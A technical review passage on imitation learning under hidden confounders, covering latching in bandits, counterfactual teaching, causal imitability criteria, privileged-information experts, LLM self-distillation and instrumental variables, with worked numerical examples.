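Here π_E is the expert's policy, π is the learner's, and the average E is over the states x that the learner reaches at time t, which are the states where the expert's labels are needed. The learner has no access to rewards, so Q is unknown. The proposed algorithm, OVI, therefore looks for a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under every value function its network can represent. It trains the policy for each time step in order, so that the states at each step are fixed before training for that step begins.

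Viano and colleagues also prove that, under this assumption alone, any offline method needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's possible policies to succeed. In their experiments, the expert's network was 64 units wide and the learner's was often narrower. OVI outperformed cloning and DAgger, with the largest gains for the smallest learners. The guarantee is loose, since halving the permitted shortfall multiplies the required queries by about 16.

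The benefit of interaction also depends on the expert. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) trained policies to assign arriving patients to physicians. DAgger helped meaningfully mainly when the expert had planned with full knowledge of future arrivals. When the expert planned without it, a single round of cloning already worked well.

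The benefits and limits of online interaction are still an open question for robots with continuous actions. Zhang and colleagues consider analyses like Foster and colleagues' ill-suited to such robots, because these analyses require the learner to match the expert's action probabilities more closely than it can when actions are continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues, who proved that errors can grow exponentially in this setting, list the question among the problems they leave unsolved.

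## What if the expert knows something the learner must work out?

Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of an expert driver who has heard a forecast of ice, which the learner hasn't, and slows down even where no ice is visible. The ice is a hidden confounder because it affects both the driver's speed and how the car responds. It is also a context, meaning it stays the same for a whole episode, so a learner with a memory could infer it from how the tyres grip.

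But the memory also holds the learner's own past actions. In the recordings, earlier fast driving is good evidence that there is no ice, because the driver had heard the forecast. A cloned policy that happens to start fast would treat its own speed as the same evidence and keep going fast.

### Reading a guess as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this mistake "self-delusion" in *Shaking the foundations*. Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

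Now suppose the model has to choose a box with no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it then treats this as the expert's choice, it computes P(prize in box 1 | opened box 1) = 1 and predicts a prize with certainty. The right answer is P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = ½, because a random choice carries no information about the prize's location.

Ortega and colleagues conclude that a model should treat its own past actions as interventions and the environment's responses as ordinary evidence. It can then learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them.

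### A bandit with five arms

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study the problem using a bandit, a row of K slot-machine arms, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which arm is correct and pulls it with probability 1 − e, otherwise picking one of the others at random. Each pull gives positive feedback if the arm is correct and negative feedback if it isn't, but the feedback is flipped with probability f. The learner sees the pulls and feedback but isn't told which arm is correct.

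Take K = 5, e = 0.1 and f = 0.4. The learner starts with no information, pulls arm 1 and gets negative feedback. These are the factors for working out whether arm 1 is correct:

| Factor | If arm 1 is correct | If a given other arm is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability that the expert pulls arm 1 | 0.9 | 0.025 |
| Probability of negative feedback | 0.4 | 0.6 |
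| Product of all three | 0.072 | 0.003 |
| Product without the expert's pull | 0.08 | 0.12 |

An off-policy learner, which trains only on the expert's data, uses all three factors. It gives arm 1 a probability of 0.072/(0.072 + 4 × 0.003), or 0.857. If the learner treats the pull as an intervention, it omits the middle factor and gets 0.08/(0.08 + 4 × 0.12), or 0.143. Only the second result is below the starting value of 0.2, as it should be after negative feedback.

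Each learner then chooses an arm by averaging the expert's policy over its beliefs about which arm is correct. The off-policy learner pulls arm 1 again with probability 0.775, and the other learner does so with probability 0.15. If arm 1 fails a second time, their beliefs that it is the correct arm become 0.993 and 0.10, respectively. The off-policy learner grows more certain of arm 1 with every failure because each pull multiplies the odds of arm 1 over any other single arm by 36, while negative feedback multiplies them by only two thirds. Swamy and colleagues call the resulting repetition "latching".

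### When the learner gets stuck

Latching depends on the two error rates. Swamy and colleagues simulated five-armed bandits for 2,000 pulls, with 100 trials for each pair of rates, and plotted the pairs at which each learner eventually matched the expert. The on-policy learner succeeded everywhere except at f = ½, where feedback carries no information. The off-policy learner switched abruptly between success and failure after small changes in either rate.

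They give no formula for this switch, but we can derive an approximate one. Suppose the learner keeps pulling a wrong arm. Each pull multiplies the odds in favour of that arm, compared with any one other arm, by (1 − e)(K − 1)/e. With probability 1 − f the feedback is negative and multiplies the odds by f/(1 − f). With probability f it is positive and multiplies them by (1 − f)/f. On average, feedback therefore lowers the logarithm of the odds by (1 − 2f) ln[(1 − f)/f]. For f below ½, the learner becomes more certain of the wrong arm over time if

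ln[(1 − e)(K − 1)/e] > (1 − 2f) ln[(1 − f)/f].

For K = 5 and e = 0.1, the left side is ln 36, or about 3.58, and the two sides are equal near f = 0.023. Feedback that is wrong more than about 2.3% of the time is therefore too weak to correct a learner's bad first guess. The formula assumes the learner never tries another arm. In the simulations, the learner sometimes did, because it copied the expert's mistakes and because Swamy and colleagues added random exploration. Allowing for this raises the threshold only to about f = 0.03.

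The formula matches the general shape of the plot. Swamy and colleagues report that the off-policy learner succeeds over a wider range of feedback errors when the expert is less accurate, and in the formula, raising e to 0.5 moves the switch to about f = 0.13. At e = 0.8 the expert chooses at random, so its pulls provide no evidence and the learner no longer latches at any f.

The formula also fits a bandit that Ortega and colleagues ran, with e = 0.4 and f = 0.25. The left side is 1.79 and the right side is 0.55, so the formula predicts latching. They print three sample runs for each of two learners. The learner that conditioned on its own pulls settled on a wrong arm in two runs, while the learner that treated its pulls as interventions settled on the right arm in all three.

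Those learners calculated their beliefs exactly, and a trained network might have behaved differently, so Vuorio and colleagues cloned the expert on the same bandit with a recurrent neural network, which has a memory. Its choices closely matched those of the faulty calculation. When they varied the two kinds of randomness, the faulty calculation matched the expert's results only if the expert was noisier than the environment.

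### Counterfactual teaching

As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, which collects labels much as DAgger does, from an expert who knows the context. At each step, the learner samples an action from its own prediction of what the expert would do, and only this action enters the history. The learner uses the expert's label only to train its prediction, with the same negative log-likelihood loss as in cloning.

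This works because the learner first pulls an arm without knowing the context. Suppose it pulls arm 1 and gets negative feedback. Across many such episodes, arm 1 is correct only 14.3% of the time. The expert names arm 1 in 15% of these episodes, so a learner trained on the expert's answers will then pull it 15% of the time. Ortega and colleagues prove more generally that if the learner can represent the best policy, minimising this loss gives the expert's average action with all past actions treated as interventions.

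The labels serve a different purpose than in DAgger, though. Ortega and colleagues point out that with a hidden context, cloning stays biased no matter how much data there is or how large the network is.

Recordings can't easily replace the expert here. If the learner pulls arm 2 in an episode where the recorded expert pulled arm 1, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. Another recording that starts with arm 2 can't be substituted, since the expert probably pulled arm 2 in that episode because it was correct. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

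### What practice guarantees

Swamy and colleagues extend the argument to tasks in which actions change the state. They measure the average imitation gap, which is the expert's average reward per step minus the learner's, as the episode becomes infinitely long. Early mistakes therefore do not increase the gap if the learner eventually stops making them.

They need two conditions, identifiability and recoverability. Identifiability requires that, for each relevant function of the hidden context, such as the reward, some function of the history comes arbitrarily close to it as the history grows. This must hold for every policy the learner might follow, which is demanding. A learner that only pulls arm 1 may discover that arm 1 is wrong but never which other arm is right, so the proof for the bandit assumes that some pulls go to other arms at random. Recoverability requires that the expert could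 undo any single mistake with a limited loss of reward, H, which plays the same role as u in the DAgger bound.

Their main theorem bounds the long-run gap for three kinds of method:

- For methods that query the expert, such as DAgger, the gap is at most H times the long-run error in matching the expert on the learner's own histories.
- For methods that practise in the environment and match the expert's rewards, such as GAIL, it is at most the long-run error in that matching.
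- For cloning, the bound is the sum of the errors at every step, including the earliest ones.

If some policy can bring the long-run errors to zero, on-policy training can find one that matches the expert's average reward, but cloning has no such guarantee. Swamy and colleagues show this with a learner that walks along a cliff and steps off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Its error shrinks towards zero, but its chance of still being on the cliff after t steps is also 1/(t + 1). It therefore almost certainly falls, and then earns nothing.

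They tested the theory on two simulated running robots. A two-legged "half-cheetah" had to run at a target speed that the expert could see, while the learner could see only whether it was running above or below that speed. A four-legged "ant" had a target speed hidden from the learner for the first 200 steps. Each learner started from 25 demonstrations, and the versions with a memory received the last five states and four actions.

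Adding the memory lowered the cloned policies' reward on both robots. It caused no sharp decline for DAgger, and with enough time DAgger predicted the expert's actions better with the memory than without it. These results support the theory's account of latching, but they are weaker evidence that a learner can use its history to catch up with the expert, since the clear gain was in prediction. DAgger also trained on states missing from the cloned policies' training data, so part of its advantage may come from reducing ordinary covariate shift.

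### Working out the context without the expert

Vuorio and colleagues replace expert queries with practice in the environment. Their method has three parts:

1. The learner acts in many episodes with different contexts. An inference network summarises each history as a guess about the context, and a second network uses the guess to predict the next state. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises large changes in the guess from one step to the next.
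2. The inference network processes the expert's recordings and attaches a guess about the context to each one. The policy then learns by ordinary cloning, with the guess as an extra input.
3. When the learner acts for itself, it updates the guess after every step and follows the matching policy.

The first part prevents self-delusion because the learner chose its practice actions without knowing the context. Those actions carry no evidence about the context, so the inference network can learn to identify it only from how the environment responds. In the driving example, the network would learn to detect ice from skidding, not from the car's speed. The technique is called variational inference because the network learns to approximate the exact probabilities.

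On the bandit, the method closely matched the correct calculation. Vuorio and colleagues then tested it on three control tasks: a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, a half-cheetah with a hidden target speed, and an ant with a hidden destination. The method clearly outperformed cloning, matched DAgger on two tasks and came close on the third. These tests used an unlimited supply of expert recordings, so they don't show how many the method needs.

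GAIL did worse than its guarantee might suggest. It beat cloning on the lander but not on the other two tasks, and it failed on the bandit. Vuorio and colleagues explain that a deterministic policy can always maximise GAIL's reward, even if the expert acts randomly.

They also prove that recordings alone can be enough. The proof requires infinitely many recordings of infinite length, each including every action in every state infinitely often. The learner can then infer from each recording how its environment behaves and what the expert does there. It averages the expert's behaviour across the recordings, giving most weight to those whose environments best explain the feedback it has received, without counting its own choices as evidence. The bandit expert takes every action often enough only because it sometimes errs. It is therefore an exception to the claim by Swamy and colleagues that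 practice is necessary to prevent latching.

All these methods assume that the context stays fixed, which Vuorio and colleagues concede is unrealistic for a long drive over changing roads. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) allows the context to change. Its learner aims for the expert's average action given the recorded history. That history includes the expert's own actions, so the learner still treats past actions as evidence and would latch in the bandit above. The method mainly deals with noise that is hidden from the expert too.

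### Experts with privileged information

Engineers often create such an expert on purpose. They train a program in a simulator with access to the exact state, called privileged information, and then train a second program, which sees only camera images, to imitate it. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with training the learner directly by trial and error.

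In their model, each observation is misleading with a small probability δ. If the environment has no randomness, the learner's uncertainty about the state shrinks quickly, and a learner that remembers everything has a total loss of only order δ over the whole task. If the state changes at random at every step, old observations become useless and losses can add up over the task. The learner therefore does better when the context never changes.

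Song and colleagues' experiments with simulated walking robots fit this. DAgger did best on all three robots when the motors were exact. When they added random motor noise on the two harder tasks, trial and error increasingly outperformed it. They also found that the best expert to copy may be one trained on a different version of the task. For a robot with a noise level of 0.2, experts trained with more noise produced better learners. Such experts probably act more alike in similar states, so it matters less if the learner can't tell the states apart.

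An expert that already has the information also never shows how to get it. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) describes a maze in which the expert sees every neighbouring square and never needs to turn, while the learner sees only three squares ahead and has to look around. More labels from this expert would not teach the learner to look around.

RAIL changes the expert instead. Two networks translate the expert's and the learner's observations into a shared code. Training makes codes for the same moment similar and codes for different moments different, so the code keeps what both can see. The expert then learns a policy by trial and error with this code as its only input, and the learner uses the same policy. Mammadov and colleagues don't let the expert's rewards alter the code, because information only the expert can see would otherwise leak into it. They report better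 results than strong existing methods, but the approach requires an expert that can be retrained, which rules out recordings of people.

On-policy self-distillation, a method now used to train language models, resembles counterfactual teaching, with a problem's reference solution as the hidden context. The student model writes an attempt at the problem. The teacher, a copy of the student that also has the solution, gives its own probabilities for each next word in the attempt, and the student learns to match them.

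Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that the best the student can do is match the teacher's average over the possible solutions. The loss that remains is the mutual information between the teacher's next word and the solution, given what the student has seen. (In the bandit with e = 0.1, the same quantity is about 1.65 bits before the first pull, and it falls as the learner works out the correct arm.)

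A student may not improve at all by imitating a teacher that knows something the student can't observe. *PAST* (2026) constructs a task in which the student must write T identical bits but initially chooses each one at random. The teacher knows the last bit of the student's attempt and recommends it at every position, so the teacher would always succeed on its own. But the student can't infer that bit from what it has written so far. Averaged over the bit's two possible values, the teacher's advice is to choose at random, so the student continues to do that.

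Real students can even get worse. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), three students trained with different kinds of privileged information scored 56%, 56% and 63% on a mathematics competition, below the 66% baseline. Some of their answers mentioned "the given solution", although the test included none. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) attributes such drops to teachers that express less uncertainty once they have the solution. As in the maze, the student then has fewer examples of how to proceed without knowing the answer.

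Hossain and colleagues measured where the teacher relies most on the solution. They cut off a small model's attempts partway and let either the teacher or the student finish them. The teacher reached the right answer in 77% of continuations of failed attempts, and the student in 37%. For successful attempts, the figures were 99% and 95%. Most of the training therefore took place on attempts where the student was least able to reproduce the teacher's reasoning.

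Their alternative, OASIS, trains only on attempts whose final answer is correct. On three mathematics competitions, the average gain from ordinary self-distillation fell from 3.05 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.14 for one with 8 billion. With OASIS, the gain stayed between 3.2 and 3.8 points, but it required generating eight attempts per problem.

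## When can a learner match an expert who sees more?

A learner with memory can often infer a hidden context that stays the same for a whole episode. Other hidden causes change from moment to moment and leave no trace in what the learner observes. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out when a learner can still match the expert from recordings alone. They assume that the causal graph is known and that the recordings don't include the reward.

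### A perfect clone with half the score

In one example, drones film a highway from above. The recordings show a driver's acceleration, X, and the speeds and positions of the driver's car and the car in front, summarised as Z. The driver also watches the front car's tail light, L, which the drones can't see. The reward Y depends on X, Z and L.

To keep the arithmetic simple, every variable is 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same, and ¬ swaps 0 and 1. Z and a hidden variable U are independent fair coin flips, and the rest follow from them:

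L = Z ⊕ U, X = Z ⊕ ¬L, Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L.

| Z | U | Tail light L | Expert's action X | Expert's reward | Reward for the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The expert always scores 1. At either value of Z, the expert picks each action half the time, so a perfect clone of P(x | z) chooses between them at random and scores 0.5 on average. No policy based on Z can do better, even with more recordings, because the right action is always the opposite of U and Z carries no information about U.

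### The backdoor test

Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable if the recorded probabilities determine a policy that gives the reward the same distribution as the expert's policy does. The match must hold in every model that fits the graph, because the learner knows the arrows but not the formulas behind them.

Their test uses d-separation, a rule for reading independence off a graph. A path is any chain of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A collider is a variable on the path where two of its arrows meet head to head. A set of variables blocks the path if

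- it includes a variable on the path that is not a collider, or
- the path has a collider, and the set includes neither that collider nor anything the collider influences, directly or indirectly.

A set d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them, and the variables are then independent given the set.

Knowing the value of a collider creates a correlation between its causes, and everyday reasoning follows the same rule. A flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated, and either can stop a car from starting. But once you know that the car won't start, learning that the tank is full makes a flat battery more likely.

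To apply the test, we delete every arrow that leaves the action X, which removes the action's effects. Any path left between X and Y is a "backdoor" path, through which something else could make them correlated. A set of variables satisfies the π-backdoor criterion if the policy can observe all of them and they d-separate X from Y in the remaining graph. The theorem is that the expert's performance is imitable if and only if such a set exists. When it does, the learner can match that performance by cloning the expert's action from that set.

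On the highway, the path X ← L → Y stays open because only the tail light L could block it, and the learner can't observe L. If L did not directly affect the reward Y, that path would not exist, and Z would block the other paths. A clone that could not observe the light would then match the driver.

One direction of the proof is short. If a set C passes the test, then P(y | x, c) equals P(y | do(x), c), and the distribution of the expert's reward is

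P(y) = Σ P(c) · P(x | c) · P(y | do(x), c),

where the sum runs over all values of x and c. A learner that draws its action from P(x | c) leaves every factor unchanged. Nobody can compute the last factor, since the reward is unrecorded, but nobody needs to.

To prove the other direction, Zhang and colleagues take a path that no set of observable variables can block and build a model along it from coin flips and exclusive ors. Each hidden coin flip reaches the reward by exactly two routes, so it cancels out when the expert acts. The learner's action cuts one of these routes, which makes the reward a coin flip. The highway example is such a model because U reaches the reward both through the tail light and through the driver's response to it.

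"Not imitable" therefore means that no policy is guaranteed to match the expert. In a particular environment, the learner may lose very little.

### Which inputs to use

A learner doesn't always need the expert's inputs to match the expert. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a driver who reacts to car horns and a learner without a microphone. The cars in front, behind and to the side determine whether a horn sounds, so a learner that can see all three directions can match the driver without hearing anything. If the learner has no side camera, its score can fall from 1 to 0.5.

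The learner should not use everything it can observe. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a synthetic dataset based on drone recordings of real traffic, in which the learner could also see whether a car on the left was braking. That car's driver responded to the same tail light, and the hidden weather affected both its braking and the reward. The left car's braking is therefore a collider on the path from the action through the tail light and the weather to the reward, so a policy that uses it opens the path.

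Zhang and colleagues measured the L1 distance between each policy's reward distribution and the expert's. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and it ranges from 0 to 2. Cloning from Z alone gave 0.0018, and cloning from everything gave 0.2937. As with the brake light, the extra input made the imitation worse. The researchers knew the right graph because they had built the dataset to fit it, so the result confirms the theorem but doesn't show that anyone could draw such a graph for a real road.

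### Matching a score without being able to compute it

Neither imitability nor identifiability implies the other, though the two are easy to confuse. Identifiability means that the recordings and the graph are enough to compute the reward distribution of any given policy.

Suppose the action X influences an outcome W, W influences an unrecorded reward Y, and no hidden variable affects more than one of them. A learner that takes each action as often as the expert does will produce the same distribution of rewards, so the expert's performance is imitable. This is true even though nobody can compute that distribution from the recordings, which don't include Y.

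Suppose the recordings include the reward Y, and a coin flip U that only the expert sees affects both the action X and the reward. The expert chooses X = U, the action determines an intermediate variable W = X, and the reward is Y = U ⊕ ¬W, so the expert always gets a reward of 1. Because the action affects the reward only through W, a standard formula gives the expected reward of any policy the learner could follow. It is 0.5 for every such policy, so the learner can compute its shortfall but can't match the expert.

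### When the recorded probabilities help

The theorem uses only the graph. Some cases that fail its test can be solved if we also use the recorded probabilities, because the policy then has to work only in models that fit those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example, which we can read as an invented medical story.

A doctor decides whether to give a drug that one patient in ten needs and that harms the others. The doctor judges each patient's need from unrecorded signs and is right 90% of the time. In 90% of cases, the drug is in the patient's blood if and only if the doctor gave it. A patient recovers if the drug is present and needed, or absent and not needed. The recordings contain the doctor's decision, the blood test result and whether the patient recovered. The patient's need is a hidden confounder, so the case fails the backdoor test.

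The doctor treats 18% of patients, and 82% of all patients recover. If a clone treats a random 18% instead, only about 70% recover. But the recordings are also enough to calculate the recovery rate if nobody got the drug. The blood test would still be negative in 90% of cases, and averaged over the doctor's past decisions, recovery is 90% likely after a negative test and 10% likely after a positive one. Never giving the drug would therefore lead to a recovery rate of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, the same as the doctor's.

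This policy matches the doctor's rate only overall. The doctor achieves 82% both among patients who need the drug and among those who don't, while the policy achieves 10% among those who need it and 90% among those who don't. Imitability is defined over the reward distribution for all cases together, so a learner can meet the definition and still fail nearly everyone in a minority.

If the expert's rate p lies between the rates a₀ and a₁ that actions 0 and 1 would give, the learner can match it by taking action 1 with probability (p − a₀)/(a₁ − a₀). The printed formulas mistakenly assign this probability to action 0. If p lies outside that range, no mixture of the two actions can match it.

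When the recordings don't include the reward, the learner needs a surrogate, one or more recorded variables that carry all of the action's influence on the reward. If treatment affected recovery only through the patient's temperature the next day, a policy that reproduced the distribution of temperatures would also reproduce the recovery rate. Zhang and colleagues call a surrogate an "instrument" when it is paired with a set of policies whose effect on it can be computed. The term has a different meaning in instrumental-variable regression. Their algorithm searches for such pairs, but its failure to find one doesn't prove that matching is impossible.

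One test of this approach used a task where the variable between the action and the surrogate was an image of a handwritten 0 or 1. Neural networks learned a model that fitted the causal graph and the recordings, and the policy was then trained inside that model. The L1 distance between its reward distribution and the expert's was 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for cloning. Since the reward was 0 or 1, these distances correspond to errors of about 3 and 9.5 percentage points in the probability of success.

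### Several actions in a row

Kumor and colleagues extend the theorem to tasks with several actions, where a later action can make up for an earlier mistake. Suppose a driver hears on the radio which of two exits is open, moves into its lane, and then takes the exit for that lane. The learner can't hear the radio, so it has to guess the lane. After the lane change, a sign shows which exit is open.

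If the learner copies the driver's rule of taking the exit for its lane, it succeeds half the time. If it uses both the lane and the sign, it has no recorded examples of what to do when the two disagree, because they always agreed for the driver. If it clones the driver's choice of exit from the sign alone, it always succeeds. If the sign appeared only after the exit, no policy could guarantee matching the driver.

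The sequential π-backdoor criterion checks the actions in reverse order. For each action, we redraw the graph so that all later actions follow the learner's policy. The action must then either pass the backdoor test in the new graph or no longer influence the reward. In the example, the lane change fails the backdoor test but no longer influences the reward, because the learner's choice of exit ignores the lane. Kumor and colleagues prove that this criterion is also necessary and sufficient, and their algorithm finds suitable inputs in polynomial time.

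They also drew 10,000 random models for each of four graphs and measured the average gap between the expert's reward and the learner's.

| Graph | Inputs chosen by the criterion | Expert's inputs, where observed | All observed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input misleads the learner | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| The learner needs an input the expert doesn't use | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| A later action can correct an earlier guess | 0.04% | 0.27% | 0.26% |
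| Not imitable | none exist | 0.19% | 0.19% |

The gaps of 0.04% and 0.05% are only sampling error, so the results agree with the proof. But even the wrong inputs lowered the score by less than 0.3% on average, whereas they halved it in the hand-built examples. Hidden variables probably rarely cancel out as exactly in a random model as they do in those examples. The theorem therefore shows how badly imitation can fail, but failing the criterion doesn't imply a large loss.

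### Doing better than the expert

Matching the expert is a modest goal if the expert is mediocre. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to learners that try to infer the reward. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version in which the learner sees outcomes, such as the distance to the car in front, and knows a family of reward functions that includes the true one. It looks for the policy π that solves

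min over π, max over R of E[R(Y)] − E_π[R(Y)],

where the first average is the expert's reward and the second is the learner's. The learner thus prepares for the reward function R that would make it look worst next to the expert.

Suppose accelerating always gives a good outcome, the driver accelerates 90% of the time, and each good outcome has an unknown positive reward α. A learner that always accelerates earns α, while the driver earns 0.9α.

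Hidden confounders can also make this method fail. Suppose the driver accelerates exactly when the car in front isn't slowing down, and the learner can't see whether it is. Every recorded outcome is good, whichever action the driver took, so an ordinary method rates every policy as equally good. If the car in front slows down half the time, always accelerating earns only half the driver's reward.

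The remedy is to restrict the policy to a minimal set of inputs that passes the sequential test. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the outcomes of such a policy can be computed from the recordings, whereas a single unnecessary input can make this impossible. In a simulation where such a set existed, a learner with partial knowledge of the reward beat the expert, and cloning from suitable inputs matched the expert. The ordinary versions of both methods did worse than the expert. The driving example has no such set, so the remedy doesn't apply there.

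### A compass in the wind

Most of these tests involved only one or two actions. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the theory to simulated robots that take a thousand or more steps. The paper uses a small example with exact answers to explain the problem.

A robot can reach its goal by an exposed route, which works only when there is no wind, or by a sheltered route, which works 75% of the time. The expert takes whichever route the robot is facing, which is the sheltered one two times out of three. The learner doesn't know which way the robot is facing. It has a compass, but the wind deflects the needle. The compass reading is a collider, because both the heading and the wind affect it.

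| Policy | Success with wind 25% of the time | Success with wind 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Choose each route as often as the expert did | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Always take the sheltered route | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Follow the compass | 68.8% | 39.6% |

The demonstrations come from the calmer conditions, where following the compass agrees with the expert 75% of the time and always taking the sheltered route agrees only 67% of the time, so cloning learns to follow the compass. Reweighting the demonstrations, which Spencer and colleagues proposed as a remedy for covariate shift, can't change this, so the learner has to stop using the compass. For each compass reading, following the compass is the best prediction of the expert's action, so it remains the best policy however much weight each reading gets.

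In the full-size tests, a four-legged "ant" had to use such a compass to cross a maze in hidden wind, and a humanoid had to cross one during hidden tremors that disturbed a vibration sensor. The wind and tremors differed from those in the demonstrations.

The exact criterion is impractical for long tasks. For a task of 2,000 steps, choosing the inputs took over four hours, and the number of inputs grew with every step. Tagor and colleagues instead apply the criterion to a short stretch of the task and reuse the result as a sliding window. They prove that this gives valid inputs if confounding reaches back only a fixed number of steps and the causal structure is the same at every step. A hidden goal that lasts for the whole run would violate the first assumption.

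Causal BC and Causal GAIL are behavioral cloning and GAIL restricted to these inputs. The two new methods, Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn, also use these inputs. Like GAIL, they train by interacting with the environment, but they learn the long-term value of each action, using the demonstrations in place of a reward. The table shows how often each method reached the goal.

| Maze | Expert | Causal BC | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Ordinary cloning |
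|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 77.9% | 74.1% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 0.0% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 39.8% | 7.3% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 24.7% | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

Giving a learner the right inputs doesn't eliminate covariate shift. Causal BC achieved 88.9% of the expert's success rate in the ant's medium maze, 71.2% in its large maze and 30.8% in the humanoid's medium maze. Successful runs took roughly 300, 700 and over 1,000 steps respectively, so small errors had more time to build up in the longer tasks, though the humanoid is also harder to control.

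The new methods averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate across all four mazes, but the easier mazes contribute most to that average. In the humanoid's medium maze, Causal SQIL achieved 73% of the expert's rate and Causal IQ-Learn 57%. In the humanoid's large maze, the comparison means little because even the expert nearly always failed.

Ignoring the compass helps only if the compass is misleading enough. When Tagor and colleagues reduced its deflection to 15% of the original, ordinary GAIL reached the goal in 80.5% of runs in the ant's medium maze, compared with 76.6% for Causal GAIL. Under the same wind as in the demonstrations, the ordinary methods earned about as much as the causal ones, so testing only in that wind would not have revealed the problem.

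The maze task also doesn't meet the full criterion. The expert knows which way the ant is facing and the learner doesn't, and this heading affects both the expert's action and where the ant goes next. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the learner's remaining inputs carry enough information to approximate the expert. Their results support this argument for these mazes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

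### Who supplies the graph?

All these methods need someone to draw the causal graph, including its hidden variables. De Haan and colleagues didn't require this, but they assumed that the learner sees everything the expert sees. Kumor and colleagues argue that the graph is "a fundamental requirement", because an agent has to get its knowledge about hidden variables from somewhere.

In the highway example, whether a clone can match the driver depends on whether the tail light directly affects the reward. The recordings don't include the reward, so they are identical either way. No causal discovery algorithm could settle the question from such recordings, however many there were.

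But the same fact makes a wrong graph dangerous. An engineer who leaves out the arrow from the tail light to the reward will conclude that cloning is guaranteed to match the driver, when it may score only half as much, and she can't detect the mistake from the recordings. Tagor and colleagues warn that one missing arrow from a confounder to the action can invalidate the chosen inputs. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues concede in a later paper, *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, that the necessary causal structure "might not always be available".

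## Can hidden noise be removed from recorded demonstrations?

Recordings that fail the graphical criterion for imitability can still be enough if we also assume something about the formulas behind the arrows, such as that the hidden variable is noise that adds to the expert's actions and soon dies away. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies this case, with a quadcopter pilot trying to fly straight on a windy day as one example. The recording shows how the aircraft moved, which combines the pilot's steering with the push of the wind. A lasting gust has already moved the aircraft, so it affects both the position that the learner takes as input and the action it has to predict. Regression therefore learns part of the wind's push as if it were the pilot's steering.

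Querying the pilot would give labels free of the wind's effects, but the methods below use only recordings. They also can't drop the affected input, as Tagor and colleagues do with their compass, because that input is the position the pilot steers by.

### The bias in numbers

Let sₜ be the aircraft's distance in metres to the right of the intended line, and aₜ its sideways movement in one time step. The pilot corrects a fraction k of the drift at each step. Each gust uₜ is independent of the others, with mean 0 and variance 1, and affects two successive movements:

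aₜ = −k·sₜ + uₜ + uₜ₋₁, and sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ.

The gust uₜ₋₁ is part of aₜ, but it was also part of aₜ₋₁, which brought the aircraft to sₜ. Its covariance with sₜ is 1, and the variance of sₜ works out at 2/k. Regressing action on position therefore gives the slope

−k + 1/(2/k) = −k/2.

Cloning learns only half of the pilot's correction, however many flights we record. If k is 0.5, the pilot steers back 0.5 m for every metre of drift, but the clone steers back only 0.25 m. An aircraft that is too far right has probably just met a gust from the left that is still blowing, so the pilot's response looks weaker in the recordings than it was. In the same wind, the variance of position is 8 for the clone and 4 for the pilot, so the clone strays about 40% further.

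### Instrumental variables

Economists have long dealt with this kind of bias by using an instrumental variable, or instrument. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, explains the idea with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a learner that doesn't know about holidays may conclude that higher prices increase sales. The price of fuel can serve as an instrument because it meets three conditions:

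- Relevance: fuel costs affect ticket prices.
- Exclusion: fuel costs affect sales only through ticket prices.
- Independence: fuel costs have nothing to do with the hidden cause of demand, the holidays.

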